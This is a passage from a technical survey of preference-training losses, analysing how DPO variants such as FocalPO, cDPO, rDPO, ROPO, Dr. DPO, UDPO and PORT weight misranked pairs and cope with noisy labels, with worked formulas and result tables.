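Developers can also emphasize difficult pairs by leaving out the easy ones. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the smallest reward gaps. The gap is the same quantity as the margin, but they computed it with a model that had already been through preference training, then trained a different model on the selected pairs.

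They ran the method on four datasets with between 61,000 and 385,000 pairs. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three contain automated judgments. The comparison methods included training on all the pairs, choosing a tenth of them at random, choosing diverse pairs and choosing pairs whose text is hard to compress. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO, and GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The win rates below are corrected for GPT-4o's tendency to favor longer answers.

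| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected tenth beat the full dataset on seven of eight scores when the uncorrected win rates are also counted. A random tenth beat the full dataset on four of the eight, so part of the advantage probably came from training on less data. The random tenth is a fairer comparison, and the selected tenth beat it on all eight scores, by an average of about 1.2 points.

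The method did less well at training reward models. The selected tenth again beat the random one on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points of total accuracy, but it beat the full dataset only on SHP. On the Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning fell from 84 percent with all the pairs to 61 percent with the selected tenth. But accuracy on safety was 1.4 to 4.3 points higher than with the full data on all four datasets.

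The selected pairs also tended to be longer, and choosing the longest tenth of the Skywork data produced slightly more than a quarter of the gain over random selection.

The theory behind the method has a mistake in it. Qi and colleagues argue that small gaps teach the most because DPO's weight σ(−m) reaches its maximum of one half when the gap is zero. In fact the weight keeps rising toward 1 as the gap becomes more negative. Their own equations include this limit, but they set negative gaps aside as a sign of inverted preferences that well-aligned data shouldn't contain. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 survey, also describes the weight as largest when the two scores are similar.)

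Their selection procedure includes negative gaps, though. It ranks pairs by the signed value of the gap, so the pairs that the selecting model ranks most strongly against the label come first. If that model misranks more than a tenth of the pairs, every selected pair is misranked. That seems likely, because the model in Song and colleagues' run misranked 29 percent of even the cleanly labeled pairs in HH-RLHF.

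On this reading, the experiment supports emphasis more strongly than its designers claimed. They thought they were training on borderline cases, but they were probably training on the pairs that a competent model misranks most severely, and this worked better than training on a random sample. One possible reason is that few of the misranked pairs in their datasets have flipped labels. Another is that a different model selected the pairs, so many of them may have been easy for the model being trained.

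Other selection experiments favor easier pairs. Selective DPO, which Qi and colleagues included as a baseline, discards the hardest pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that pairs with a large difference in quality scores gave better results than pairs with a small one. That finding mainly concerns near-ties, which are often ambiguous, but a model can also misrank pairs that aren't near-ties.

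Near-ties show a problem with emphasizing errors, because the size of an error doesn't indicate its importance. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) compares two pairs. In one, the winner is far better, but the model gives the label a probability of 50 percent. In the other, the responses are almost equally good, but the model gives the label a probability of only 8 percent. The logistic loss gives the first pair a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.92, so training emphasizes the pair that matters less. In combinatorial problems, a program can measure the quality of each solution and correct for this, but a typical preference dataset records only which response won.

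*Skywork-Reward* favored difficult pairs in its safety data but dropped those its model had misranked. The pairs came from a dataset that prefers refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. An early version of the reward model already ranked the ordinary pairs well, so the team dropped those and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts are deliberately tricky. Training on all the adversarial pairs hurt the model's general judgment more than it helped with safety. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere.

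This is evidence against training on misranked safety pairs, at least in that mixture of data. It doesn't show whether the discarded pairs were mislabeled or too hard for the model to learn without damage.

### Pairs that DPO doesn't correct

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks before training, although its emphasis on those pairs is intended to fix most of them. They trained three models, with up to seven billion parameters, on HH-RLHF and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked pairs when held-out loss was lowest. DPO mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly.

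The explanation lies in what counts as misranked. Chen and colleagues compared the plain probabilities of the two responses, whereas DPO's margin measures only the change since the start of training. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more probable the loser is than the winner under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if

m ≥ β · c

Suppose both responses are 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the reference model gives each of the loser's tokens a probability about 28 percent higher than the winner's. These differences add up to a c of about 50. With β = 0.1, the margin has to reach 5 before the ranking changes. At that margin, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.007, so the pair almost stops affecting training while the model still prefers the wrong response.

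DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, so it doesn't emphasize the pairs that the model misranks at that point. Chen and colleagues' result shows that DPO's emphasis misses these pairs, but it doesn't show what would happen if a loss did emphasize them. Even so, the result is often taken as proof that emphasizing misranked pairs is futile, and Liu and colleagues cite it as a reason for FocalPO, their loss that reduces the emphasis on such pairs.

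Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze the same problem in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They describe a region in which the model still prefers the labeled loser, but less than the reference model did. DPO's loss keeps falling as a model moves through this region, and its gradient weakens before the model leaves it. They propose adding a constraint that the labeled winner be the more probable response.

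Some of this is by design, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model is meant to preserve some of that model's preferences. If 90 percent of judges prefer the winner, the optimal solution to the RLHF problem with β = 0.1 shifts the log-ratio by about 22. That is enough to correct the ranking when c is 10 but not when it is 50.

But the penalty explains only a small part of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues calculated that with ideal training, four widely used open models would typically have ranked between 93 and 99 percent of the pairs in a validation set correctly, but they actually ranked only 40 to 42 percent correctly. Longer responses have lower probabilities, which lowers the models' accuracy when the preferred responses are long, but adjusting for length raised it only to 53 or 54 percent.

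It isn't clear that DPO should correct all of these pairs. The hard-to-learn pairs were much longer and had more ambiguous labels than the easy ones, so some of the uncorrected "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own answers improved together. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse. A loss that forced every ranking to match its label could easily push a model into that later stage.

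### When the winner also becomes less probable

A larger margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred response has become more probable. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the margin also grows if both responses become less probable and the rejected one falls further. Researchers call a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training *likelihood displacement*.

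For example, suppose the log-probability of the winner falls by 10 and that of the loser by 40. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from zero to 3, and DPO treats the pair as nearly solved. But the winner is now about 22,000 times less probable than before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody has compared with either of these two. Chen and colleagues warn that some may be undesirable. If the winner was a refusal, the model might be less likely to give that refusal than before training, even though the margin rose.

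Weight functions can't detect this because they depend only on the margin. Stronger emphasis could make the problem worse for pairs whose responses share most of their wording, since lowering the probability of the loser's words can also lower the probability of the winner's. Reducing the weight of misranked pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because it can also occur in pairs with a positive margin.

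### Testing both directions

FocalPO reverses the idea of focal loss. It multiplies the logistic loss by p^γ instead of (1 − p)^γ, so the factor shrinks when the model disagrees with the label:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ · log p

weight = p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ · log p)

Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05. At that value, the formula's weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although they describe it as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero.

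| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal, γ = 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.028 | 0.0006 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

FocalPO is best thought of as DPO with somewhat less emphasis on errors, not as a method that focuses on pairs the model already ranks correctly. It still weights a pair at −4 about 1.4 times as heavily as an undecided one, and it gives solved pairs almost exactly the weight that DPO does.

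Liu and colleagues compared FocalPO with DPO on two models. GPT-4 labeled the preference data for one, and a reward model labeled the data for the other. They measured win rates on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with a version of GPT-4 as judge.

| Model and test | DPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, AlpacaEval | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, AlpacaEval corrected for length | 48.2 | 54.7 |
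| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, AlpacaEval | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, AlpacaEval corrected for length | 20.6 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.1 |

FocalPO led on all six, but mostly by small margins. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. The 6.5-point gain after the length correction is harder to attribute to chance. SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for length, came within a point of FocalPO on the length-corrected score.

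The FocalPO paper also tested the opposite change, using ordinary focal loss to give misranked pairs more emphasis. This did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better. The paper concluded that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank correctly.

However, the two changes differed greatly in size. During a short run, many pairs keep margins between −1 and +1. Over that range, FocalPO lowers the ratio of the weight at −1 to the weight at +1 by about 10 percent compared with DPO, while focal loss with γ = 1, the version tested, more than doubles it. Focal loss also reduces the total weight as the model learns to rank more pairs correctly. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the model trained with focal loss may have learned less. The experiment shows that a large increase in emphasis did harm and a slight decrease may have helped. A fair test would change the emphasis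 by similar amounts in each direction and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

It's also surprising that a 10 percent change in relative weights could improve a model by several points, so repeated runs are especially important. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training each with five random seeds. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, FocalPO averaged 47.0 percent and DPO 49.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

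On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues themselves found that FocalPO scored 2.8 points below DPO with Llama and 1.2 points above it with Mistral. School math is also a poor measure of what preference training is for, so the 2026 comparison doesn't refute their results on chat. But it does show that a lead of two or three points is uncertain without repeated runs. Across seeds, the standard deviation of scores was 2.3 points for DPO and 3.3 for FocalPO. The best of the 20 variants led DPO by 4.1 points, and even that lead wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

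## How do robust losses limit the pull of a wrong label?

FocalPO slightly reduces DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs without assuming anything about how many labels are wrong. Other losses, which their designers call robust, do start from such an assumption. They use three mechanisms that have little in common. Some limit how confident the model can become, and some make random label flips cancel out on average. Only the third kind ignores errors, by capping the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts.

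To compare them, suppose that every competent judge would prefer one response to another, but random noise flips the label with probability η. A correctly labeled copy of this pair has a margin of m. A flipped copy has a margin of −m, because the winner and loser have traded places, and it pushes in the wrong direction. If w is the weight function, the average push toward the right answer is

(1 − η) · w(m) − η · w(−m)

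For DPO this comes to σ(−m) − η. With η = 0.2, the push reaches zero at a margin of about 1.4, where each flipped copy pushes four times as hard as a correct one but is only a quarter as common. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair, but the same balance can arise among similar pairs that the model can't easily treat separately.

### Limiting confidence

Eric Mitchell described conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It uses label smoothing, which means treating each label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε:

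cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

weight = (1 − ε) · σ(−m) − ε · σ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

The weight is DPO's weight minus a constant. At ε = 0.2 it becomes negative once the margin passes 1.4, and training then pushes the margin back down. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident in any label, including a wrong one that it has memorized.

But cDPO still emphasizes errors. At a margin of −4, its weight is 0.78, which is 2.6 times its weight on an undecided pair. For DPO, the ratio is only 2.0. cDPO subtracts the same amount from every weight, which makes misranked pairs count for more relative to the others.

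The formula σ(−m) − ε is also the average push of DPO on data with a noise rate of ε, so cDPO on clean data behaves, on average, like DPO on noisy data. If the data are already noisy, the two effects compound. With ε and η both at 0.2, the average push under cDPO reaches zero at a margin of about 0.75, roughly half the margin of 1.4 at which it reaches zero under DPO. Smoothing can help against memorization, but it doesn't undo the shrinking of margins that random noise causes.

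Liang and colleagues point out that cDPO is fully tolerant of random noise only at ε = 0.5. At that value the loss is the same for a label and its opposite, so labels have no effect, whether correct or flipped, and the best margin for every pair is zero.

### Making random flips cancel

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the sign of the smoothing term and rescaled the result. They called the method robust DPO, or rDPO:

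rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

weight = [(1 − ε) · σ(−m) + ε · σ(m)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

So cDPO subtracts a constant from DPO's weight and rDPO adds one. At ε = 0.2 the added constant is one third.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

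rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every label, including the wrong ones, but its average push on noisy data matches DPO's on clean data. Suppose the model correctly favors the better response by a margin of 4, and 20 percent of the labels are wrong. Each correct label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.351, and each flipped label pushes it down with a weight of 1.315. The average is 0.8 × 0.351 − 0.2 × 1.315, or 0.018, which is DPO's push on a clean pair at that margin. The same is true at every margin, so the average rDPO loss on noisy data equals the DPO loss on clean data.

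Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO's updates on flipped pairs push harder in the wrong direction than DPO's. The correct pairs gain the same extra weight and outnumber the flipped ones, so the average update still improves. With the right ε and enough data, rDPO would classify Long and Servedio's four examples correctly, since its average loss on them is the clean logistic loss. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't rule this out, because rDPO's loss falls below zero and keeps falling as the margin grows.

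The cancellation depends on knowing the noise rate. If the true rate is 20 percent and ε is set to 0.1, the average push reaches zero at a margin of about 1.9, so rDPO removes only part of the shrinkage. If ε is set to 0.3, the average push never falls below 0.25, and training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making the model more confident. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their proofs and recommend choosing ε by cross-validation in practice.

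Cancellation also takes more data. The rDPO paper proves an error bound for models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. By that bound, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 2.8 times as many pairs when 20 percent of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40 percent are.

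A more basic problem is that a dataset usually contains one label per pair, not an average over many. The rDPO loss equals the DPO loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin, so it is DPO plus a multiple of the unhinged loss. A network flexible enough to memorize a flipped pair can keep lowering the loss by raising that pair's margin without limit. With ε = 0.2, even a pair with a margin of +4 keeps 42 percent of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. This is uncomfortably close to the unweighted version of DPO that made a language model degenerate.

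The experimental results are mixed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs, 40 percent of which they had flipped. Another model scored how positive each review was. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. The task suits rDPO very well because there is only one quality to learn, the flips are random, and the run covers the data only 1.6 times.

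Nishimori and colleagues tested rDPO on chat data with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the method the exact noise rate. Its win rates stayed within half a point of DPO's at every noise rate they tried, probably because margins stay small in a single pass over the data. Near a margin of zero, rDPO's weights are close to a constant multiple of DPO's, and common optimizers largely cancel constant factors.

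It also helps to check which formula a paper means by "rDPO". In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) print the cDPO loss, which has a plus sign between its two terms, but call it rDPO. They also list "rDPO" as a baseline, and it is unclear which loss they ran for it.

### Symmetric losses

Symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss, get around the need to know the noise rate. Their defining condition is

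ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

With random noise, the average loss on a pair is (1 − η) · ℓ(m) + η · ℓ(−m). Replacing ℓ(−m) with K − ℓ(m) gives

(1 − 2η) · ℓ(m) + ηK

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If one model has a lower loss than another on clean labels, it also has a lower loss on noisy ones, for any η below one half. The best model is therefore the same in both cases, and nobody has to estimate η.

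The weight functions explain this more intuitively. Differentiating the symmetry condition shows that w(m) = w(−m), so a flipped copy of a pair pushes the model as hard as a correct copy, but in the opposite direction. The majority label therefore always determines the direction of the net update. Under DPO, a minority of flipped copies can counteract the correct ones, as in Long and Servedio's example.

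The unhinged loss is the only symmetric loss that is also convex. A convex loss's weight never rises as the margin grows, and a symmetric loss has equal weight at m and −m, so a loss with both properties must have the same weight at every margin. The ramp loss, which is symmetric but not convex, has constant weight between margins of −1 and 1 and zero weight outside that range.

Nishimori and colleagues compared these losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better "response". With no added label flips, reward models ranked 77.7 percent of test pairs correctly when trained with the unhinged loss, 89.8 percent with the logistic loss, 91.2 percent with the sigmoid loss and 92.2 percent with the ramp loss. The unhinged loss's poor result fits Long and Servedio's warning. The sigmoid and ramp losses may have beaten the logistic loss because some of the Bradley-Terry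 labels already favored the smaller digit, and a hundred passes over the data gave the model ample opportunity to memorize those labels.

Symmetric losses don't preserve the size of a preference. If a share P of judges prefers a response, the average push on the pair is (2P − 1) · w(m). This stays positive for any P above one half, so the ideal margin is infinite. A response that 51 percent of judges prefer therefore has the same ideal probability as one that 99 percent prefer. Nishimori and colleagues proved that symmetric losses still preserve the ranking of responses, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve on the reference model. Their proof assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover instance-dependent noise.

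### ROPO

Liang and colleagues wanted to keep some of DPO's sensitivity to the size of a preference, so they combined its loss with the sigmoid loss. The derivation is short. Adding α times the sigmoid loss to DPO's loss gives −log σ(m) + α · σ(−m), and the weight is the sum of the two weights:

σ(−m) + α · σ(m) · σ(−m) = σ(−m) · [1 + α · σ(m)]

ROPO multiplies this by 4α/(1 + α)², which makes the maximum weight exactly 1. In most of the experiments α is 14, so the weight peaks at a margin of about −0.1 and falls to 0.31 at −4. However negative the margin becomes, the weight never drops below the multiplier, about 0.25, because the DPO part of the loss still contributes. ROPO therefore discounts extreme disagreements heavily but doesn't ignore them.

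Liang and colleagues proved that the sigmoid term tolerates random noise, but the combined loss tolerates it only partly. With 20 percent of the labels flipped and α = 14, the average push on a pair that all judges agree about reaches zero at a margin of 3.8. That is much better than DPO's 1.4, but the sigmoid loss has no such limit.

They say they keep the DPO term partly because softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities. At α = 14, the term provides little of this benefit. On clean data, a response that 60 percent of judges prefer gets an ideal probability of about 88 percent, compared with 60 percent under DPO. They found that smaller values of α worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summarization, which they attribute to good summaries being less a matter of taste.

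The full ROPO method also discards pairs with high losses and generates new ones. In an ablation on chat data with the original labels, ROPO's loss alone scored 89.2 percent and DPO scored 90.6 percent. Capping may slightly lower the score on fairly clean data, but the DPO score came from a separately trained public model, so the comparison is rough.

### Dr. DPO and the sign of the tilt

Dr. DPO gives less weight to misranked pairs, although Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* as optimizing against the worst case. In distributionally robust optimization, the field from which they borrow the idea, this means preparing for the reweighting of the data that would hurt the model most. That reweighting puts more weight on examples with high losses, which in preference training are the misranked pairs, so a worst-case method should emphasize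 them.

A tilted loss makes the difference easy to see. It replaces the average of the individual losses with

(1/t) · log[average of e^(t · ℓ)]

where the number t is the tilt. Each example's gradient gets an extra factor proportional to e^(t · ℓ). A positive tilt favors examples with high losses, and as t grows the formula approaches the largest loss in the dataset. A negative tilt favors examples with low losses and approaches the smallest one. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

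The Dr. DPO loss is

−β′ · log[average of e^(−ℓ/β′)]

where ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair and β′ is a positive setting. This is a tilted loss with t = −1/β′, so the tilt is always negative. The sign comes from the setup. Wu and colleagues look for the reweighting that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels. Since the log-likelihood is minus the loss, they find the reweighting on which the model does best.

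An example in the Dr. DPO paper confirms this. It has one correct pair with a loss of 0.1 and one flipped pair with a loss of 1.0. With β′ set to 0.1, the correct pair gets a factor of about 2.0 and the flipped pair about 0.0. The paper calls this a worst-case distribution, but a true worst case with the same amount of tilt would reverse the two factors. The flipped pair's margin is only about −0.5, so at this setting Dr. DPO discards pairs that the model misranks even slightly. At the recommended default, β′ = 1, the factors are a milder 1.42 and 0.58.

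At the default setting, Dr. DPO's loss becomes −log[average of σ(m)], because e^(−ℓ) equals σ(m). Minimizing this loss means maximizing the average of σ(m), which is the same as minimizing the average sigmoid loss. A pair's weight is therefore proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m), as it is under the sigmoid loss. Over a full dataset the two methods have the same best solution, so Dr. DPO tolerates random flips as the sigmoid loss does. Over small batches they differ slightly, since Dr. DPO also divides each pair's weight by the batch's average σ(m).

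So Dr. DPO has a good theoretical justification, but it comes from symmetry, not worst-case optimization. On HH-RLHF with the original labels, Wu and colleagues measured a win rate of 56.7 percent for Dr. DPO and 54.4 percent for DPO. Dr. DPO's win rate was five points higher after they flipped 40 percent of the labels. Wrong labels are very unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of a few points in these win rates are probably unreliable.

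*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies worst-case reasoning in its usual sense. It takes the worst case over the preference probabilities, on the grounds that human preferences are inconsistent and that collecting more data won't settle them. Suppose an adversary may lower the probability that a label is right from 1 to 1 − δ. If the model ranks the pair as the label does, the adversary lowers the probability, and the weight becomes σ(−m) − δ, as in cDPO. If the model ranks the pair the other way, the label already gives the highest loss, so the adversary leaves the probability at 1 and the weight stays at DPO's σ(−m). This method therefore limits the model's confidence but doesn't reduce the pull of a misranked pair.

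*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the adversary move the data themselves by a limited distance. The practical algorithm adds a penalty for losses that change quickly when the data change. The paper's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for the square-root bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved for DPO. It is an open question whether a better analysis could close this gap.

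### Unbiased DPO

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at a capped loss by modeling the errors directly. If each label has a probability ε of being flipped, the probability of seeing the recorded label is (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m). Their method, unbiased DPO (UDPO), makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. Apart from a constant, the loss is

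UDPO loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)]

The weight function has a natural interpretation. Let q be the probability that the labeled winner really is better, given both the model's prediction and the label. By Bayes' rule,

q = (1 − ε) · σ(m) / [(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)]

weight = q − σ(m)

The weight is how much the label should change the model's prediction. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of zero, a label raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent, for a weight of 0.30. At a margin of −4, it raises the probability only from 1.8 to 6.8 percent, for a weight of 0.05, because the model's prediction is so strong that the label is more likely wrong than right. If ε is zero, the label is treated as certain, so q is 1 and the weight is DPO's σ(−m).

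This formula also shows how the choice between emphasis and capping depends on the noise rate. At a noise rate of 1 percent, a label at a margin of −4 raises the probability that the labeled response is better from 1.8 to 64 percent. The weight is 0.63, or 1.3 times that of an undecided pair. The same disagreement should therefore produce a large correction when labels are nearly always right and almost none when one in five is wrong. This assumes that the model's probability is accurate, which it may not be on the requests that safety training is meant to correct.

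Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss in 2024 but did not adopt it. They considered it biased because its average on noisy data differs from DPO's loss on clean data. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because its best solution on noisy data is the right one. Both statements are true, but for training, the location of the best solution seems to matter more than the value of the loss there. UDPO reaches that solution without giving wrong labels extra weight.

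Wang and colleagues also say that overestimating the noise does no harm, and they prove that UDPO still finds the ideal solution when ε is above the true noise rate. But they assume that one response would always be preferred if there were no noise, so the ideal solution is to be completely certain of that response. When judges really disagree, an overestimate exaggerates the majority's view. If no labels are flipped and ε = 0.2, a response that 75 percent of judges prefer gets an ideal probability of 92 percent, and one that at least 80 percent prefer gets 100 percent. The ranking stays correct, so the exaggeration matters less than a wrong ε does for rDPO.

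In tests on UltraFeedback with the original labels, UDPO had a win rate of 74.3 percent with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, against 65.4 percent for DPO. IPO, which uses a squared loss and isn't designed to ignore errors, reached 72.7 percent. Most of UDPO's gain with Llama may therefore have come from restraining overconfidence rather than discounting wrong labels. With a Qwen model of the same size, however, IPO achieved only about a third of the gain, scoring 57.8 percent against 60.6 for UDPO and 56.3 for DPO.

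The capping losses differ most in how they treat extreme disagreement:

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.066 |
| UDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

Dr. DPO at its default has the same row as the sigmoid loss, up to a constant factor.

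### Cutting off extremes and weighting single words

Developers can also limit the effect of wrong labels without designing a new loss curve. Winsorized DPO (wDPO), a 2026 method, takes its name from winsorizing, the statistical practice of replacing values beyond a cutoff with the cutoff itself. If the cutoff applies to the loss, pairs beyond it have a constant loss and stop affecting training, but if it applies to the weight, they continue to affect training at the maximum weight. DPO's weight is already below 1, so only a lower limit would change it. A limit of 0.5 would give every misranked pair the same weight, as MadaBoost did, and Long and Servedio's theorem would still apply.

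Trimming removes pairs altogether. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) ranks the pairs by an impact score and drops the K highest before training. This removes pairs whose labels would matter a lot if they were wrong, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. An attacker can't influence the selection by flipping labels. The paper's bound has one term for the distortion from losing good pairs and another for the flips that survive. A larger K reduces the damage an attacker can do but takes the model further from what DPO would learn on the full clean data.

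All of these methods treat a response as a unit, although an error may sit in a few words. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give the example of an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the largest city. Most of the sentence is fine. PORT therefore gives each token position its own weight inside the DPO margin:

token weight = γ · exp[−ρ · (F_l − F_w)]

F_w and F_l are the percentile ranks, within the current batch, of the probabilities that the model gives to the winner's and loser's tokens at that position. A large gap means the loser's token ranks much higher than the winner's, which PORT treats as a sign of a bad label.

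At the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights can range only from 1.11 to 2.02. The most suspicious position keeps more than half the weight of the least suspicious one, so PORT is a mild correction. Every weight is also above 1, which has an effect similar to raising DPO's β by about half, so a fair comparison would tune β separately for each method. Comparing the tenth token of one answer with the tenth token of another also seems odd, since the answers may be about different things by then.

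According to the theory behind PORT, weights should be small where a label is likely to be wrong and the gradient is large. Nobody can observe the noise rate of an individual pair, and calculating every token's gradient takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues use the rank gap in place of both. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it stands for, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that quantity.

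The PORT experiments used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with 30 percent of the labels flipped, and ran three seeds. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, PORT had a win rate of 67.6 percent, compared with 64.8 for the best competitor, which selects pairs during training, 61.6 for Dr. DPO and 56.8 for DPO. With a smaller Qwen model, PORT scored 53.6 and the pair-selection method 53.8. Token weights look promising, but these results don't establish that they are better than selecting good pairs.

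### The price of capping

A model trained with a capping loss is slow to correct large errors. Suppose a correctly labeled pair has a very negative margin and only its own gradient moves that margin. The table shows how long the margin takes to return to zero under each loss, relative to DPO's time. Learning rates are chosen so that every loss produces the same size update for a pair with zero margin.

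| Loss | From m = −4 | From m = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| UDPO, ε = 0.2 | 3.1 | 67 |
| Sigmoid | 6.3 | 167 |

ROPO's minimum weight makes little difference at −4 but a large difference at −8, where the other two capping losses give the pair almost no weight.

Under DPO, a pair's margin becomes this negative only when training on other pairs pushes it down. Capping therefore favors whatever the model learns first, which will usually be the pattern in the most common pairs. If a rare kind of request calls for the opposite response, its correct labels lose weight as the model becomes more wrong about them. The problem can begin at the first step when developers continue training an existing reward model or use a method such as SimPO that has no reference model. In those cases, the model's old mistakes immediately produce negative margins, and a capping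 loss reduces the weight of the pairs that would correct them.

Capping can also start too early. Zhu and colleagues derived a condition under which reducing the weight of suspicious pairs is guaranteed to bring the gradient closer to its clean value. For random noise, the noise rate must exceed the average of σ(−m). That average is one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for any noise rate below 50 percent, and reducing weights then removes more good signal than bad. In Song and colleagues' run, a typical clean pair still had a σ(−m) of about 0.42 after 1,200 steps, so the guarantee would have applied only if more than about 40 percent of the labels were wrong. Capping might still help when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the case for capping is stronger in long runs, where the model has had time to separate the correct pairs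 and begins to memorize the flipped ones.

A cap also affects examples that aren't mislabeled. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studied a related cap outside preference training, in an optimizer that estimates gradients from changes in the loss and limits the size of each update. When the experimenters randomly mislabeled some of the data, the limit applied to the mislabeled examples significantly more often than to the others, and test accuracy improved at noise rates up to 40 percent. The paper attributes the benefit to a lower weight on all hard-to-fit examples, including those whose correct label is unclear.

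Liang and colleagues raise the same concern about the filtering step in ROPO, which might remove a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because someone mislabeled its responses. To keep such prompts, they have the model write new responses to each discarded prompt, pair these with the original responses, and add the pair with the lowest loss back to the dataset. They always label the model's response as the worse one. But the pair with the lowest loss is also the comparison that the model already fits best.

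## At what noise rate does ignoring errors begin to pay?

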